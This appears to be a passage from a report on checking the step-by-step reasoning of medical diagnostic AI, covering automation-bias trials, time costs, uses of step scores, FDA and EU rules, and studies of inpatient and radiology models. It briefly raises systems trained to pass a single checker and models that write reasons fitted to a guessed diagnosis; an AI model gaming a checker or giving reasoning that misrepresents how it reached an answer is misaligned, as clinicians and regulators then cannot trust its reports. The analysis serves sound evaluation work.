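The closest study is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

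One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light color (red, amber or green). Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physician's reasoning against an expert rubric. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

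This is good evidence that warnings can help, but the rating covered a whole recommendation, so a doctor who saw a low rating for the invented trace would still have to work out that S4 was the problem. The physicians also received the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

Developers have built tools that flag individual reasoning steps for users other than clinicians. *VeriLLMed* (2026) compares a model's diagnostic reasoning with a database of medical relationships and displays recurring errors to the model's developers. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for general users who want to inspect a model's reasoning. The tool's designers first surveyed nine experienced users about how they look for errors.

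Step warnings could work less well on a ward than the traffic-light trial suggests, because half the trial's recommendations contained a serious error. When wrong steps are rare, most warnings can be false alarms, and doctors might start to ignore them. Doctors might also pay less attention to unflagged steps, as radiologists did when an AI missed a cancer. A checker without access to the laboratory record could leave S4 unflagged and make the doctor less likely to look it up.

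### What checking costs in time

AI reasoning can save radiologists time, mainly by helping them write reports. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists saw either a model's labels alone or its full reasoning with a draft report. A label such as "pneumothorax" (air around the lung) saved almost no time, because the radiologists still had to find and describe the abnormality. The full reasoning and draft saved substantial time, even though they confirmed every finding.

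*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that the average time to read a CT scan and prepare a report fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes with AI. The radiologists estimated these times themselves. The evaluation didn't test accuracy or safety, so it can't show whether they saved some of that time by checking less.

Time savings are less clear when the task is diagnosis, without a report to draft. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with access took 519 seconds per case and had a diagnostic score of 76%, while the others took 565 seconds and scored 74%. Neither difference was significant.

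Checking every step could take longer than this. The clinicians in Chung and colleagues' VeriFact study took roughly two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, checking the six steps of the invented trace would take 15 minutes, longer than the physicians in the 2024 trial spent on an entire case. The estimate is rough because finding one laboratory result is usually quicker than searching years of notes, and checking S1 or S2 means looking at an image.

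Physicians in the 2024 chest X-ray experiment spent far less time than that on the AI's advice, averaging 19 to 24 seconds before giving their final diagnosis. They took about as long when the advice was wrong as when it was right. Divided among six steps, that time would allow three or four seconds for each, enough to read S4 but not to open the laboratory record.

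## What a step score can support in clinical use

Doctors are unlikely to have time to check every step, so most checking has to be done before a system enters clinical use, or by software running in the background. People who approve or buy diagnostic systems can use step scores in several decisions, but the scores can't show that a system is safe for patients.

### Decisions a step score can inform

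| Decision | How the score helps | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two versions of a system | Shows whether an update makes more wrong steps | The same cases, checker and way of splitting traces |
| Finding weak error types | Shows, for example, that many errors involve dates | Enough errors of each type to compare |
| Sending cases to review | Picks out traces with a flagged step | Staff time for false alarms |
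| Withholding an answer | Holds back a diagnosis until a doctor has looked at the case | A plan for patients whose case gets no answer |

Comparing two versions of a model is probably the safest use of a step score, because many of the checker's faults affect both versions. If the checker misses a quarter of date errors in each, the difference between their scores can still be informative. The comparison doesn't work if the developer trained the new version on the checker's verdicts.

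Finding the types of error a model often makes doesn't require a precise score either. A developer who sees many errors like S4 could attach the sample date to every blood test result the model receives.

The last two uses depend heavily on the false alarm rate. Suppose a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others. A six-step trace with no errors then has a 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% chance of at least one flag, so a system that withheld its answer after any flag would withhold about a quarter of the answers from such traces. The developer could count only flags on steps that affect treatment, but someone would have to decide in advance which steps those are.

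### From missed errors to harm

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 cases through a system, and 40 of them contain one dangerous wrong step each. A checker with 75% error recall flags 30 of these steps and misses 10. The effect on patients depends on whether the physician notices an error and whether an unnoticed error changes the treatment.

In this invented example, half of all uncorrected errors change the treatment. The columns differ in whether there is a checker and how physicians respond to it.

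| | No checker | Checker, careful physicians | Checker, less careful physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors corrected | None flagged | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Unflagged errors corrected | 16 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Treatments changed | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The checker has the same recall in the last two columns, but it halves the number of changed treatments in the first of them and prevents none in the second. The second result could occur if physicians get used to ignoring false alarms and start to trust any step without a flag. With the 5% false alarm rate from above, about 250 of the 960 cases without a dangerous error would also get a flag, so only about one flagged case in ten would contain a dangerous error.

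The number of changed treatments doesn't measure how many patients are harmed, because a wrong treatment may be fatal or may do no damage before a doctor corrects it the next day. The 40 errors also exclude omissions, such as the possible blood clot missing from the invented trace. The 75% must be the checker's recall for dangerous errors, which may be lower than its recall for errors in general.

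A step score is even weaker evidence for unsupervised use. In the middle column, physicians correct four of the ten unflagged errors, and the other six change three treatments. Without physicians, all ten errors would go uncorrected and change five treatments. Finding the real numbers requires studying what physicians do with the system and what happens to their patients.

### The rules in the United States

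The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets them. In short, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors;
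2. work from medical information, such as a laboratory result or a radiologist's report;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The model in the running case reads an X-ray, so it fails the first condition and is a device, however clear its explanations are. In the FDA's examples, software that ranks possible diagnoses from an image is also a device. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, if the software meets the other conditions and only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate.

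A checker that verifies S1 by measuring the heart also analyses an image, so it would probably be a medical device too if a hospital used it in patient care.

The fourth condition is the closest to step checking. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software needs, how it works and how they tested it. The output should also give the doctor relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. In one example, software for people with chronic lung disease shows the date of the measurements it used. A similar display for S4 would show that the blood test is two years old.

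The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet this condition, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also warns that automation bias increases when there is little time. A system used on very breathless patients could therefore be ineligible for exemption, even if it never processed an X-ray.

The four conditions are law, but the FDA's recommendations for meeting them are not binding. The recommendations concern whether a doctor can review the basis for the advice, and don't set a minimum share of correct reasoning steps.

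These rules may change for generative AI, which includes models that write reasoning traces. In an August discussion paper, which doesn't create any requirements, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risk of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Under the proposed framework, the FDA would consider how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies responded. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments.

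### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that use AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group may fall outside this category, such as some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. Industry groups wanted medical devices to follow device law alone, but the EU kept them subject to the AI Act as well.

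Two of these duties are relevant to reasoning traces. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the developer measured it, foreseeable risks, and, where relevant, how to interpret the output. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect and read the system's logs, which could help a hospital investigate an error like S4.

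The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. This seems sensible, but knowing about the bias may not prevent it, and a doctor can only override an error after noticing it.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, sets the following dates:

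| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit where device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

Other systems on the market before August 2028 must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hospital buying a system now therefore can't count on these protections, though it could ask for the same information in the contract. EU device law still applies in the meantime.

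### Whether regulators ask for step-level evidence

No regulator appears to require a step score. The FDA's decision support guidance and the two EU articles call for information that helps people understand and question an output, but not for tests of each reasoning step. A developer could include a step score among its accuracy measures under Article 13.

There are good reasons not to require a minimum step score yet. Dividing the same reasoning trace into steps differently can change its score, and two checkers can disagree about the same step. A required minimum would also encourage developers to train their systems to pass one checker. It seems better for regulators to ask for the evidence behind a score before they set a pass mark.

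### An inpatient study of ten models

A hospital also needs evidence from cases like its own. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans, radiology reports, blood tests and doctors' notes. Panels of two specialists agreed on the correct diagnoses for 300 cases. The researchers had chosen 161 of these because the models and the ward doctors disagreed most on them.

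Three language models then scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on several measures, including how safe it would be to treat the patient based on that diagnosis instead of the panel's. They scored the ward's original diagnoses in the same way.

Depending on the model, 10% to 18% of diagnoses got a low safety score, meaning that major or critical harm was likely, compared with 20% to 23% of the ward's diagnoses. The text calls these safety scores, but a table caption calls them a combined score that also covers accuracy. On these figures, the models seem to have done better than busy doctors, but even the best ones made a potentially dangerous diagnosis in about one case in ten.

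That rate depends heavily on the judges, who were about one point stricter than the specialists. When Bassett and colleagues adjusted the judges' scores to match the specialists' and narrowed the definition of severe risk, the rate fell below 3% for every model and for the ward.

Some of the diagnoses marked as dangerous may also have been right. Panels more senior than the first reviewed 20 cases in which the models and the first panel disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first panel when judged against the senior panels' diagnoses. This is only suggestive, because the cases were few and the senior panels had seen the models' answers.

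The judges gave the reasoning in each case a single mark from 1 to 5 and didn't score the individual steps. These marks correlated closely with the marks for diagnosis (0.85). Bassett and colleagues conclude that this rules out superficial pattern matching, but a model that guessed a diagnosis and then wrote reasons to fit it could produce the same result. The judges also didn't see the patients' records, so they couldn't have caught S4.

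Two other findings matter to a buyer. The two Claude models returned a diagnosis in only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted at most 100 images, and their average scores left out the cases they didn't answer. The models also relied on radiologists' reports. Six of the seven models compared did worse when the researchers accidentally supplied the reports at a resolution too low to read. A hospital that wants a diagnosis before a radiologist has reported the scan can't assume the models would perform as well.

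The researchers ran these models in late 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones. Bassett and colleagues recommend using such models for supervised decision support, not autonomous diagnosis.

### Aidoc's review of finished reports

The medical AI company Aidoc measured how many errors remain after a radiologist has worked with its AI, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know. Its investigational product, First Read, drafts radiology reports from images. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes the company's preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which ones involved First Read.

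| Reports with a discrepancy likely to matter clinically | With First Read | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% |

If the AI caused the whole difference, it would prevent about 20 such discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. A buyer should ask how the company decided which cases radiologists would read with First Read. If those cases were easier, or the radiologists who read them were more skilled, some of the difference would have appeared without the AI.

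The study counts errors in reports, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed. It also can't show whether the AI misread an image or the radiologist introduced a mistake while editing. A step score could help tell these apart. But neither this study nor the inpatient study scored steps, so neither shows whether systems with better step scores lead to fewer errors in practice. A developer could test this by scoring the AI's steps and reviewing the finished reports for the same cases.

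### What a developer should report

Developers could put much of the necessary information in a model card, a short summary of how a model works and performs. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance, includes an example. For a system with a step score, a buyer should ask for:

- the versions of the model and checker, and the rules for splitting traces;
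- the evidence the checker had, and the share of steps it couldn't check;
- the number of wrong steps per case, by type and severity, and a separate count of omissions;
- the checker's error recall and false alarm rate on the model's own errors, with the number of errors behind each figure;
- whether the developer used the same checker or scoring rule to train the model;
- how many cases got no answer or went to a person for review;
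- how often physicians caught wrong advice, and how often the errors they missed changed treatment;
- results for patients and hospitals like the buyer's own.
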